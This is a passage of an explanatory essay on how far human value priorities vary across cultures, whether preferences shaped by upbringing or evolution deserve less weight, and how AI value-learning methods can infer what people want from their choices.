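In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found more agreement than disagreement between countries about value priorities. They used three data sets: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. According to Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, country accounted for an average of only 2–12% of the differences between individuals. Only conformity showed the pattern that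 Fischer and Schwartz would expect of a shared national culture.

The Global Preferences Survey (Falk and colleagues, 2018) gives similar results for economic preferences. It covers 80,000 people in 76 countries, with samples meant to represent each country's population. Falk and colleagues chose the questions partly by how well the answers had predicted choices involving real money in an earlier experiment. For each of the six preferences they measured, differences between countries made up between 7% and 14% of the total variation.

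Other attitudes vary more. *Progressing Discourse from “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) analysed answers to 243 World Values Survey questions from 87,882 people in 59 countries. The table combines its averages for several topics with the figures from the other two projects.

| What researchers measured | Share between countries |
|---|---|
| Value priorities (Fischer and Schwartz) | 2–12% |
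| Willingness to punish unfairness (Falk and colleagues) | 7% |
| Trust (Falk and colleagues) | 8% |
| Willingness to take risks (Falk and colleagues) | 9% |
| Views on science and technology (Palikot and colleagues) | 9% |
| Returning favours (Falk and colleagues) | 12% |
| Altruism (Falk and colleagues) | 12% |
| Patience (Falk and colleagues) | 14% |
| Views on migration (Palikot and colleagues) | 17% |
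| Religion (Palikot and colleagues) | 26% |
| Sexuality (Palikot and colleagues) | 31% |

People in different countries considered family about equally important but differed a lot on the importance of religion. Palikot and colleagues suggest that evolution may leave cultures more freedom in some matters than in others. Children die without somebody to care for them, so every society has to value families, but keeping children alive doesn't require a particular role for husbands or grandmothers. They proposed this and two rival explanations after seeing the results, and none of the three fits clearly better than the others.

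### What a small share can hide

A share of 10% may sound negligible, but it allows sizeable differences between particular countries. Suppose 10% of the variance in a preference for autonomy lies between countries. If answers in every country follow a bell curve of the same width, the standard deviation of the national averages is a third of the standard deviation within each country:

√(0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.33.

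If one country's average concern for autonomy is a standard deviation above the mean of all national averages, and another's is a standard deviation below, a random person from the first country would care more about autonomy than a random person from the second about 68% of the time. The difference is proportionally larger for strong preferences. If people leave home against their parents' wishes only when their concern for autonomy is at least two within-country standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages, about 4.8% would leave in the first country and 1.0% in the second. Visitors would notice that difference even though most of the variation is within each country.

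Measurement error also makes the share look smaller, because it adds to the variation within each country but mostly averages out of the national figures. In the Global Preferences Survey, 13.5% of the variance in patience lies between countries. If half of the remaining variance were error, the true share would be

13.5 / (13.5 + 43.25) ≈ 24%.

A more basic problem is that cultures can cross national borders, and a country can contain several of them. A strict Baptist family and a secular family in the same American town bring up their children very differently, and the resulting differences in preferences are counted as variation within the United States. The share of variation between countries, like a heritability estimate, also misses whatever is the same everywhere, such as a value that parents in every country teach with equal success.

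Countries differ in wealth, climate and the age of their populations as well as in culture, so differences in their preferences may have other causes. Palikot and colleagues say their results can't establish whether cultural norms cause the differences they found.

### Sharing money in small-scale societies

Most people in these surveys went to school and live in countries with courts, employers and shops. Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied behavior in very different settings by running economic games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. They published the main results in 2001 and 2005. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, usually worth at least a day's wages. The second player can accept the proposal or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any positive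 amount.

University students in industrial countries usually offer 40–50%, and responders often reject offers below 20%. The range across the 15 societies was much wider. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the average offer was about 26%, and responders almost never rejected low offers. In Lamalera, an Indonesian village where crews hunt whales together and divide the catch by detailed rules, the average offer was nearly 60%. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders rejected offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues explained that accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it whenever the giver chooses, and puts the receiver in a lower position until then.

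Offers alone are ambiguous evidence about preferences. A Machiguenga player who expects the other player to accept anything has no need to offer half, whether or not he cares about fairness. Refusals are more informative because the responder knows the offer and doesn't have to predict anything. A student who turns down an offer of 15% and an Au man who turns down 60% both give up money, but each would probably find the other's decision baffling.

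Described more generally, the two refusals look alike. Both men may be protecting their standing, one because he doesn't want to be treated as a fool and the other because he doesn't want to be in someone's debt. The games also showed that in every society, people's average behavior differed from that of purely selfish players.

Average offers tended to be higher in societies where people bought and sold more and where they gained more by cooperating outside the family. Individuals' wealth, age and sex explained little of the variation in offers. This suggests that people played the game according to habits from their daily lives. The Orma, herders in Kenya, recognised one game as a version of *harambee*, their custom of collecting contributions for projects such as a school. But the sample from each society was small, and societies with more trade also differ in other ways, so the comparison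 can't show that markets make people generous.

### When circumstances change

People in different cultures might behave differently because they face different incentives rather than because they have different preferences. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, counts something as a preference only if it explains what a person does outside the institution that first encouraged the behaviour. Someone who shares his catch because the neighbours are watching may only be responding to his situation. If he keeps sharing after moving to a city where nobody would know, generosity has become one of his preferences.

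German reunification came close to such a test. East Germany was communist until 1990, when its people came under West German laws and institutions almost overnight. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) analysed a survey that asked Germans in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private provision should protect people financially when they were old, ill or unemployed. East Germans wanted the state to do more than West Germans did, even after allowing for differences in income and other incentives. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. It had narrowed by 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

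The division of Germany was an imperfect natural experiment. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann pointed out in 2020 that the two parts of the country already differed before the war, for example in the size of the working class, and that millions of people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who stayed may have been more comfortable with a powerful state than those who left. Earlier differences and migration explain less well why the gap between East and West narrowed after reunification. Still, the preference that changed may have been fairly specific. East and West Germans could have valued security equally but disagreed about who would provide it reliably.

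Random assignment avoids the problem of who leaves and who stays. Fabian Kosse and colleagues (2020) studied disadvantaged German children aged about seven to nine. They randomly chose 212 to be offered a mentor, usually a university student who spent an afternoon a week with the child for about a year, and compared them with 378 children who received no offer. They measured how willingly the children shared and trusted others, and asked mothers about helpful behaviour. The children offered a mentor became more prosocial, meaning more inclined to help and trust others, and the difference remained two years after the programme ended. It was large enough to close the gap with children from better-off families.

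This is strong evidence that circumstances can change how much children care about others, because the offer of a mentor was made at random. But the mentoring took up only one afternoon a week in one country, so the result can't show how much a different culture would have changed the children. The children could also still have had stable tendencies, since a mentor could make every child somewhat more generous without changing who was most generous.

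Bowles describes five ways in which markets and other economic institutions could have such effects on a whole population. They frame decisions, so people may choose differently among the same options when a market seems to have produced them. They offer outside rewards, which can interact with people's wish to feel competent and in control. They influence who deals with whom and for how long, and a reputation for honesty is more useful among people who will meet again than among strangers. They also determine what people do all day. In an experiment Bowles cites, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke had people do sets of tasks for less than four hours, without mentioning family or society, and reported changes in their attitudes to both. Finally, institutions affect how children learn, through schools and through the qualities parents think their children will need.

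A change of role can change a person's preferences. When a factory worker becomes a foreman, he gives orders that he used to resent. The psychologist Leon Festinger expected him to adopt the opinions of other foremen fairly quickly, because it is uncomfortable to act against one's own views every day. Bowles admits that little of the evidence for his five effects would convince a determined sceptic. The two German studies came later and are better designed, but they show that preferences change without showing which of the five effects caused the change.

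### Whether the same answers mean the same thing

People who rate a value equally highly can have different things in mind. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which Turks valued equality as much as other Europeans did, but supported equality between men and women less strongly. Within Turkey, people who valued equality more in the abstract were slightly less likely to support gender equality. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The examples differed between countries in several ways, but in a second study, with 677 participants, people could match examples from another country to the right value. People in different countries understood the same words but thought first of different actions, so surveys of abstract values probably make cultures look more alike than they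 are in daily life.

Response styles cause a different problem, because some people use only the top of any scale and others avoid it. Schwartz and Bardi corrected for this by shifting each sample's average to the same point, so that only the relative importance of the ten values counted. Fischer and Schwartz also considered whether people judge themselves against their neighbours. A man who is fairly obedient by world standards might call himself rebellious because everyone he knows is more obedient. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that neither response styles nor such comparisons explained their results.

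Shifting the averages could hide a real difference, since everything might matter more to some people than to others. *Intraspecific economics* (Schulz, 2025) discusses an evolutionary argument that this is unlikely. Human livers all work in much the same way, because natural selection favours livers that work well and humans share recent ancestors, so we might expect people to evaluate things in much the same way too. Schulz objects that people learn much of their psychology from their culture, whereas liver function isn't learned. Belonging to one species therefore isn't enough to show that people's preferences are on the same scale, though he thinks a better evolutionary argument could support some comparisons.

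It is also hard to find people the modern world hasn't influenced. Most participants in Schwartz and Bardi's study were teachers or students, who have spent more time in schools than the general public. Some of the agreement could come from mass education, paid work and national governments rather than human nature. Schwartz and Bardi found that, outside Africa, a country's degree of industrialisation was at most weakly related to how well it matched the common ranking. But they think the ranking depends on conditions found in societies with at least some industry. Modern institutions don't make everyone alike, either. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported in 2024 that values such as tolerance and self-expression had been diverging between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

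### One cluster, several or a spread?

If nearly all humans had the same core, their preferences should form one tight cluster. Several clusters would suggest a few stable ways of ordering priorities, and a wide spread would suggest no common answer. The result depends on how finely one describes the preferences, as it does when comparing one person's preferences across different upbringings.

Most countries form one cluster in their average rankings of broad values, and the African samples may form a smaller one. But a national average can describe almost nobody, as when half a country gives autonomy a weight of 0.2 and the other half gives it 0.8. In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) therefore recommend describing a culture by the distribution of its members' priorities. About nine-tenths of the variance is within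 countries, so individuals look much more spread out than national averages do.

People within a society may also fall into groups. *Endogenous Partitions*, a working paper, uses World Values Survey data from 81 countries to divide each society into groups whose members give similar answers. Using just two or three groups reduced the differences within groups substantially, by about ten times as much as dividing people by traits such as gender. In the United States, the groups differed mainly in religious and moral values. This doesn't prove that people come in distinct types. Even if answers to one question form a single smooth bell curve, splitting it in the middle leaves each half with 64% less variance than the whole.

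Describing preferences in more detail reveals more variation. Gvirtz and colleagues gave 80,814 people a questionnaire with two items on security, one about being organised and the other about having a stable government. Answers to the two were only weakly related, with a reliability of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so two people with the same security score may want different things. Gvirtz and colleagues studied age, not culture, but they found that combining items into broad values concealed differences between age groups. Combining items could also conceal differences between countries.

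The broad ranking rules out a world in which most societies prize power above honesty and loyalty, but it is less helpful when values near the top conflict. For the woman with a sick father and a job offer in a distant city, benevolence is a reason to stay and self-direction is a reason to go, and people in all but the exceptional samples rate both highly on average. Her neighbours' expectations may then decide her choice, depending on how much she values conformity, the one value for which Fischer and Schwartz found a clearly cultural pattern.

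## Do unshaped preferences deserve more weight?

Suppose the woman with the sick father has a core, such as a wish for respect that she would have kept in any home. A friend advising her might ignore what her neighbours taught her about duty and give more weight to what she would have wanted anywhere. The friend would be assuming that a preference counts for less if upbringing produced it. No preference is completely unshaped, since natural selection shaped even the taste for sugar. "Unshaped" here can only mean unshaped by upbringing and culture. The best support for the friend's assumption comes from cases where people stop wanting what they can't have, or where others have manipulated them.

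### Sour grapes

In an old fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter from a book first published in 1983, Elster (2016) uses the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who measure welfare by whether people get what they want. These utilitarians would have to say that the fox loses nothing if someone keeps him away from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he expected to go without them. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people form them by adjusting their aspirations to what is possible for them. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he sees this adjustment as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable.

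In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women in a dry part of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it, because they knew no other way of life.

Suppose a council can pay for one well and asks two villages how much they want clean water, from 0 to 10. The first village lost its supply last year and answers 9. The second has never had clean water and answers 2, although a well would improve health equally in either village. If the council follows these answers, the second village misses out because it has gone without for longer. If people adapted completely to whatever the council did, their preferences couldn't help it decide.

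Manipulation raises similar doubts. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, borrows Roger Crisp's example of a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People who arrived with no desire for ice cream want some by the interval, and think they want it because ice cream is nice. Someone brainwashed into joining a cult may likewise describe her conversion as seeing the light.

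Someone who believes in a core can explain what is wrong in these cases by saying that people's circumstances have hidden or replaced their real preferences. The village women would presumably have wanted clean water if they had grown up almost anywhere else, and the recruit would have wanted nothing to do with the cult.

But the varied-upbringing test doesn't reliably detect adaptive preferences. If the grapes had been out of reach in every life the fox could have led, he might have called them sour in every life. In 1850 no country let women vote in national elections, so a woman could have been indifferent to voting under every upbringing available at the time, and the test would have counted that indifference as part of her core.

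The explanation would also make too many preferences suspect. Most people who love playing the harp would never have missed it if nobody had shown them one, but few of us would think their love of it is suspect.

### What went wrong with the fox

Suppose a runner injures her knee, deliberately takes up swimming and comes to love it. Like the fox, she has changed what she wants because of what she can't have. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't think it threatens her autonomy (her ability to govern her own life).

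Colburn agrees, but finds Elster unclear about what separates the runner from the fox. The difference can't just be that the fox's change was unconscious, because people don't consciously decide to become hungry or sleepy either. Asking whether a person approves of her own desires is also not enough, because her upbringing may have produced that approval too. Marilyn Friedman gives the example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but has learned to wish she didn't have such rebellious desires.

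Colburn answers that the fox's preference has a covert explanation, meaning one that can hold only while he is unaware of it. Once the fox realises that he calls the grapes sour only because he can't reach them, he can no longer dislike them for being sour. A cinemagoer who learns about the adverts may still want ice cream, but she then either needs another reason for wanting it or has a craving she would rather not have.

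Ordinary upbringing often passes this test. The woman can say that her parents taught her to put family first and that she thinks they were right, so knowing where the preference came from doesn't stop her from holding it. She would fail the test if her parents had frightened her with stories about cities to keep her at home, and she now believed that she stayed because of the crime figures.

John Christman looks at how a desire developed. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, accepts that nobody is self-made, and asks when people's values are still their own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions for a desire to be autonomous:

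1. The person did not resist the desire's development when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. This lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. The reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The fox fails the third condition. The cinema audience probably fails the first, since most people would object if they noticed the adverts. The woman's sense of duty passes if she would have accepted her parents' teaching when she understood what they were doing, and if they hadn't taught her that questioning it was wicked.

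Christman considers how desires were formed because a person's present state of mind can be misleading. A skilled manipulator could give someone a coherent set of desires, and the victim might build a whole life around them. But Christman doesn't rule out a method of changing desires just because it is strange. A smoker who asks a hypnotist to remove her craving has chosen how her desires will change, and could be governing herself in doing so.

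He still has to specify who judges the process. A girl whose parents raised her to be deferential may not resist further lessons in deference, and a four-year-old can't assess what she is learning. The second condition covers the worst cases, but parents influence how their children reflect as well as what they want. *Autonomy and History* also argues that theories requiring a desire to have proper origins are too demanding, and that so is a rival theory, which ignores origins but requires people to decide that a desire is worth keeping. Many people have never examined their fondness for rainy Sundays, for example, but the fondness still seems to be their own.

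Even with these problems, the historical account explains the fox and the cult recruit better than the absence of shaping does. It also applies to inborn wants. If a man would have had a violent temper in any home, but would have resisted its development if he could, the temper fails the first condition. A love of the harp that he owes entirely to one teacher may pass.

### Who decides that a preference is adaptive?

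Outsiders can easily call a preference adaptive when they merely disagree with it. In a book discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Serene Khader instead defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and we believe they might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. The preference doesn't have to be irrational or unconscious, and she doesn't think it shows a lack of autonomy.

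Khader identifies three common mistakes in applying the label. One is to assume that people prefer, all things considered, whatever they choose from bad options. A woman who takes badly paid work may only prefer it to having no work. Another is to overlook a forced trade-off between different goods. Khader's example is a woman who doesn't want to risk HIV but has unprotected sex with her husband because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused. The third is to mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation, as someone might by assuming that the woman who stayed with her father must have been oppressed.

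The reviewer finds these mistakes illuminating but has doubts about the definition. If a woman is choosing sensibly in bad conditions, there may be nothing wrong with her preference, and it is unclear why we should call it adaptive. The reviewer also objects that Khader infers too much from the harm that can come from accusing people of lacking autonomy, since such an accusation can be disrespectful even if it is true.

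Khader's third condition resembles the varied-upbringing test, since both depend on what a person would want in other circumstances. But she gives special weight to better circumstances, and needs an idea of flourishing to identify them. The village women's indifference to clean water is a problem because dirty water makes people ill, whether or not a wish for clean water belongs to their core.

Philosophers still disagree about whether adaptation itself is ever what's wrong with adaptive preferences. *In defense of adaptive preferences (2009)* argues that many of them are fully rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to identify those that are not. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, discusses Dale Dorsey's more radical claim that adaptation is irrelevant and something else explains whatever is wrong. On any of these views, preferences don't gain authority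 merely because upbringing didn't shape them.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

An inborn preference also has a history, and the process that produced it was not designed for anyone's benefit. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Creatures that counted an action's danger in its favour would have died early and left few descendants. So it is unsurprising that people nearly everywhere value their own survival, favour their children over strangers, return favours, and want to shun or punish those who harm them. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they sometimes had good reason to kill another man's children.

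She thinks this influence was mostly indirect. Selection shaped basic tendencies, such as feeling drawn to help someone who has helped you, which then influenced the judgements people put into words. She thinks most of the differences in whether people accept a particular judgement probably come from culture, upbringing and other non-genetic causes. The twin studies of values suggest that genes may matter more than she thinks, but her argument depends only on the claim that very different basic tendencies would have led to very different judgements.

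Street argues against value realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes, even the attitudes they would have after reflection. Realists have to explain how evolution's influence on our values relates to these independent truths, and she offers them two options.

They can say that there is no relation. In that case, evolution has pushed people's values around as wind and tides push a boat whose crew hopes to reach Bermuda. People's values might be right by luck, but most are probably mistaken. Reflection can't correct them, because people can only judge some of their values by others, which evolution has also distorted.

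Or they can say that evolution favoured people who recognised the truth about value. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation because a simpler one doesn't need an independent truth about what is good. Returning favours helped our ancestors survive and reproduce by encouraging cooperation, just as pulling a hand away from a hot surface protects the hand.

She concludes that we should give up realism and think of value as depending on people's attitudes, for example on which judgements would survive reflective equilibrium. In that case, it doesn't matter that evolution supplied many of our starting attitudes. People can still be wrong about particular values, as when someone thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment but would drop this view after comparing it with their other beliefs.

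Some realists reply that if survival and pleasure really are good, evolution could have led people to value them even if people had no ability to detect goodness. *Reason monolithism (2023)* argues that T. M. Scanlon's form of realism avoids Street's dilemma as she stated it but faces another version.

Neither side gives inborn preferences an advantage. Street points out that her argument would also work for any other cause that shaped our values extensively enough, so upbringing presents realists with the same problem as natural selection. Those who follow her in rejecting realism judge a preference by whether it survives scrutiny, wherever it came from.

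### Debunking some values but not others

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines how arguments like Street's affect the choice of values for AI systems. It explains such arguments with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection's influence on our beliefs about value like the effect of the pill.

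Global arguments apply this reasoning to every value in some domain, such as morality. Dale and Saad think these are probably the least plausible, since it may be more sensible to reject such an argument than to give up most of one's beliefs. Local arguments target particular values. Philosophers have used them against retribution, selfishness and the preference for our own species.

Dale and Saad don't claim that these arguments succeed, but a person who gives a debunking argument even some credence may have reason to hold the targeted value less confidently. Rejecting realism doesn't remove the problem, because if value depends on what people would endorse with full information, learning how a value evolved could help change their minds.

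Local debunking can give an inherited preference less weight than a learned one, the opposite of what the friend assumed. But the pill comparison applies equally to a parent or a school. Someone who discounts her desire for revenge because evolution produced it should also ask whether the people who taught her to forgive had any better way of finding the truth.

Keith Stanovich also argues for resisting some inherited wants, but he is concerned with people's interests rather than moral truth. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he builds on the idea that natural selection favours genes that get copied, whether or not this is good for the people who carry them. Whatever helps genes spread, which he calls their "interests" as shorthand, often helps the person too, since people who avoid fire live longer. But the two can conflict, and Stanovich thinks people should then put their own interests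 first. Couples already do this when they use contraception to enjoy sex without having children.

Stanovich borrows a thought experiment from Daniel Dennett. Someone who wants to survive for centuries in a frozen capsule builds a robot to carry and protect it. Nobody can predict what the robot will face, so it needs broad goals and the ability to work out what to do. If it developed goals of its own, it would have no obvious reason to sacrifice them for the capsule. He compares people to the robot and their genes to the passenger.

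He doesn't think people should trust everything they have learned, because ideas can also spread without benefiting those who hold them. He is especially wary of ideas that discourage people from questioning them. People can't examine all their goals from outside, so he recommends testing some at a time while relying on the rest. This makes it hard to say exactly what a person's own interests are, apart from the goals that genes and culture gave her. Still, his argument shows that knowing why evolution produced a want doesn't oblige anyone to serve the same end.

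### Hanson's two extremes

Hanson begins with the same history but leans towards the opposite conclusion. He is more interested in strange choices, such as what kind of distant future to prefer, than in everyday ones. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, he argues that people's values are detailed enough for the world they usually face but very vague about other possible worlds. To apply their values there, people have to find patterns in their past choices and intuitions, much as a scientist draws a curve through scattered points. The scientist treats points that the curve misses as errors, and a person similarly has to decide which influences on her choices were errors.

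At one extreme, she could treat none of them as errors. Someone who chose the middle camera only because the shop also displayed an expensive one could say that she has come to value the middle camera. She would then try to keep her later choices consistent with this one, however accidental it was.

At the other extreme, she could see herself as a product of natural selection, acting on both genes and culture, and conclude that her core aim is to keep succeeding at it. Her other values would then be guesses about how to succeed. If a love of music or a sense of fairness no longer helped her descendants to last, she would regard it as an error that should be removed.

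Hanson can't find a principle for drawing a line between these extremes. Joining a community that specialises in strange questions would bring social acceptance, but that seems to him a poor way to discover what he really values. He finds it hard to accept every random influence, so he is tempted by the other extreme. He admits this may seem awkward and asks what other principled options there are.

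One commenter denied that a principle was needed. The commenter argued that people can admit their values depend on their biology and on when and where they live, and still apply them to the distant future, which is no more inconsistent than wanting cake. On this view, unless there are moral facts independent of anyone's mind, people have to choose an answer because there is no correct one to discover.

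Another commenter argued against the second extreme with a thought experiment. In one future, a person's descendants are mouse-like rodents without human intelligence, which aliens carry around the galaxy and protect for millions of years. In the other, the descendants are intelligent but far fewer, and the aliens confine them to Earth. The rodents do better by the standard of natural selection, but the commenter expected Hanson to prefer the intelligent descendants. If he does, he cares about what his descendants are like, and he still has to choose which traits matter.

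The rodents are a serious problem for Hanson's preferred extreme. That position also has trouble combining genetic and cultural selection. A celibate priest with a thousand converts has spread his ideas but not his genes, and deciding whether he succeeded requires a further judgement. More fundamentally, being produced by selection doesn't make success in selection a person's aim, as Stanovich's robot illustrates.

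The reply that contingent values can simply be one's own avoids these difficulties, but by itself it is too permissive, because the cult recruit could say the same about her devotion to the cult. Adding a historical test like Christman's would give Hanson a reason to reject some influences and keep others. He would still need a way to extend the remaining values to strange futures, where even people with sound histories may disagree.

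### Revenge and equal treatment

The views differ most clearly over wants with different origins. The table shows roughly what each view implies about a wish for revenge, which, on Street's account, comes largely from evolution, and a wish to treat strangers as equals, which many people have to learn.

| View | Revenge | Equal treatment of strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Core preferences count for more | Has priority if it persists across upbringings | Has less weight if it depends on upbringing |
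| Christman | Counts if the person would have accepted how it developed | Counts on the same condition |
| Street | Stands if it survives scrutiny by the person's other values | Stands on the same condition |
| Local debunking | Loses support if evolution explains it | May gain support if bias against outsiders loses it |
| Stanovich | Resist it where it harms the person | Keep it if it withstands questioning |
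| Success in selection | Keep it where it helps descendants last | Keep it on the same condition |
| Contingent values can be one's own | Keep it if one still wants it | Keep it if one still wants it |

Only the view in the first row gives the desire for revenge more weight because it is inherited, and that seems to count against the view. A woman who has learned to forgive her brother would not normally think his old offence deserves more attention because she would have resented it whatever home she had grown up in.

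But neither want has a single origin. Feuding societies teach people whom to punish and how severely, and a child may learn to treat strangers fairly partly because she already dislikes seeing people suffer. Even the view in the first row might favour equality, since people in most of the countries Schwartz and Bardi studied ranked universalism, which includes equality, near the top. Debunking revenge may weaken the belief that a thief deserves to suffer, but it doesn't affect the claim that punishing him will discourage other thieves.

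Debunking can also go too far. Dale and Saad worry that an AI system that learned to reject an evolved bias towards one's own group might go on to reject people's justified concern for friends and family. Similarly, if the woman discounted every want that evolution helped to produce, she would have to discount her love for her father along with any grudge against him.

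## What should a value-learning machine aim at?

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from evidence, such as the choices they make, and acts on what it infers, instead of working from a list of human values supplied by its designers. A friend advising the woman with the sick father can ask what she wants, notice when she hesitates, and draw on years of knowing her, but the designers of a system to help her have to decide what counts as evidence of her wants and which of them the system should serve.

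One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behavior. The function gives each action or outcome a number for how good it is for that person. Chatbot developers use a related method, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people chose. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) notes that such methods rely on revealed preferences, the ones people express through their choices. These can differ from what people would want if they were rational and well informed. People also choose under constraints that a machine may not see. For example, a woman may take badly paid work because she can find nothing better.

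### Why choices don't determine preferences

What people do depends both on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions, and an observer sees only the result. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They call the decision procedure a planner, p, which takes a reward function, R, and produces behaviour, π. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

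p(R) = π.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any preference, however odd.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test of self-control in which a young child points at one of two trays, knowing that she will get the treats on the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so receive two. This behavior has at least four possible explanations.

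| What the child wants | How she decides | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| As few treats as possible | Picks the best option | Points at five, gets two |
| As many treats as possible | Picks the worst option | Points at five, gets two |
| As many treats as possible | Can't stop herself pointing at what she wants | Points at five, gets two |
| Nothing in particular | Always points at the fuller tray | Points at five, gets two |

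Nearly everyone would choose the third explanation, but only because they already know something about three-year-olds. A machine that assumed people choose well would infer that the child prefers fewer treats, and would take some away to help.

Watching the child for longer wouldn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit the evidence, doesn't work either. Adding a line or two to the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour can produce a theory in which she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds, or one in which she wants the opposite and always fails. Both are almost as simple as an explanation can be. The correct account is probably longer, because it needs extra information to separate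 her real wants from her mistakes.

Designers therefore have to add assumptions that behaviour can't confirm. They might assume that regret is a sign of a mistake, or that people choose worse when they are tired. Most of us make such assumptions about each other, and they are usually useful. But they don't help much with the woman who stayed with her father. She wouldn't have regretted either choice, so the assumption about regret gives no reason to call either one a mistake.

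### Watching someone who is still learning

People often have to try things before they know what they like. Someone new to a film service might watch a western, two comedies and a documentary before discovering that she prefers thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from choices like these. In their model, a learner chooses repeatedly and finds out how rewarding each choice was. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards.

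They first assume only that the learner's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by simply treating whatever the learner chose last as her favourite. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss under this rule is at most the learner's plus 1.

But no method can reliably recover the rest of her preferences under this assumption. Suppose there are three genres and she always chooses thrillers. Her rewards might be 1 for thrillers and 0 for the other two, or one third for all three. She loses nothing by choosing thrillers in either case, so the observer can't tell from her choices whether she likes comedies less than thrillers. A film service that ran out of thrillers couldn't use those choices to decide what to offer her instead.

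The observer can learn more if the learner sometimes picks options she likes less, and picks them less often the less she likes them. In the standard formula for this, the probability of choosing option a is proportional to

e^(β · R(a)),

where R(a) is her current estimate of the reward and β measures how consistently she picks what seems better. If she eventually chooses thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, the difference between their rewards is

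(1/β) · ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1/β.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the observer's error under this assumption. In their main example, the learner's own estimates improve fairly quickly, and the observer's average error also shrinks over time as long as the learner keeps trying every option often enough.

However, the observer has to know β. If β is 1, she likes thrillers one unit more than comedies, but if it is 2, the difference is only half a unit. A value for β is the sort of added assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

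A more basic assumption is that the learner has a fixed reward function to discover. That seems reasonable for a child tasting chocolate for the first time, but it doesn't fit someone who comes to love thrillers because her friends keep taking her to see them, or B, who gives autonomy little weight after one upbringing and a lot after another.

### Looking behind the choices

Sotala thinks that value learners need to know why people prefer what they do. He gives an example from American law, which traditionally gave landowners control of all the air above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, landowners could in principle have sued every airline that crossed their fields. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The decision was presumably easy because owners lost very little of what they had cared about. A machine that knew only that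 people preferred unlimited ownership couldn't have worked out how little they would lose.

He defines human values as concepts that people have come to value for their own sake because they associate them with past rewards. These rewards include food, relief from pain, and some emotions and moral reactions. The brain marks the concepts with good or bad feelings, which change with the situation. For example, a familiar route home may seem unpleasant to someone walking alone at night. This view resembles shard theory and Byrnes's account of how rewards become attached to ideas.

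A machine using this definition would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map which concepts that person associates with good or bad feelings. When it was unsure about a new situation, it could predict how rewarding the person would find living in it. Sotala gives more weight to what people like than to what they crave, because people can feel driven to do things they don't enjoy. He calls this a preliminary conjecture and says the theory isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

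The approach would help with the child, since her disappointment at getting two treats would count as evidence. But it doesn't help find a core. The woman's warm feelings about family duty come from the rewards she received in her parents' home, and in her other life she would have had equally warm feelings about independence. By Sotala's definition, family duty and independence are each a real value of the person who has it.

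### What language models pick up

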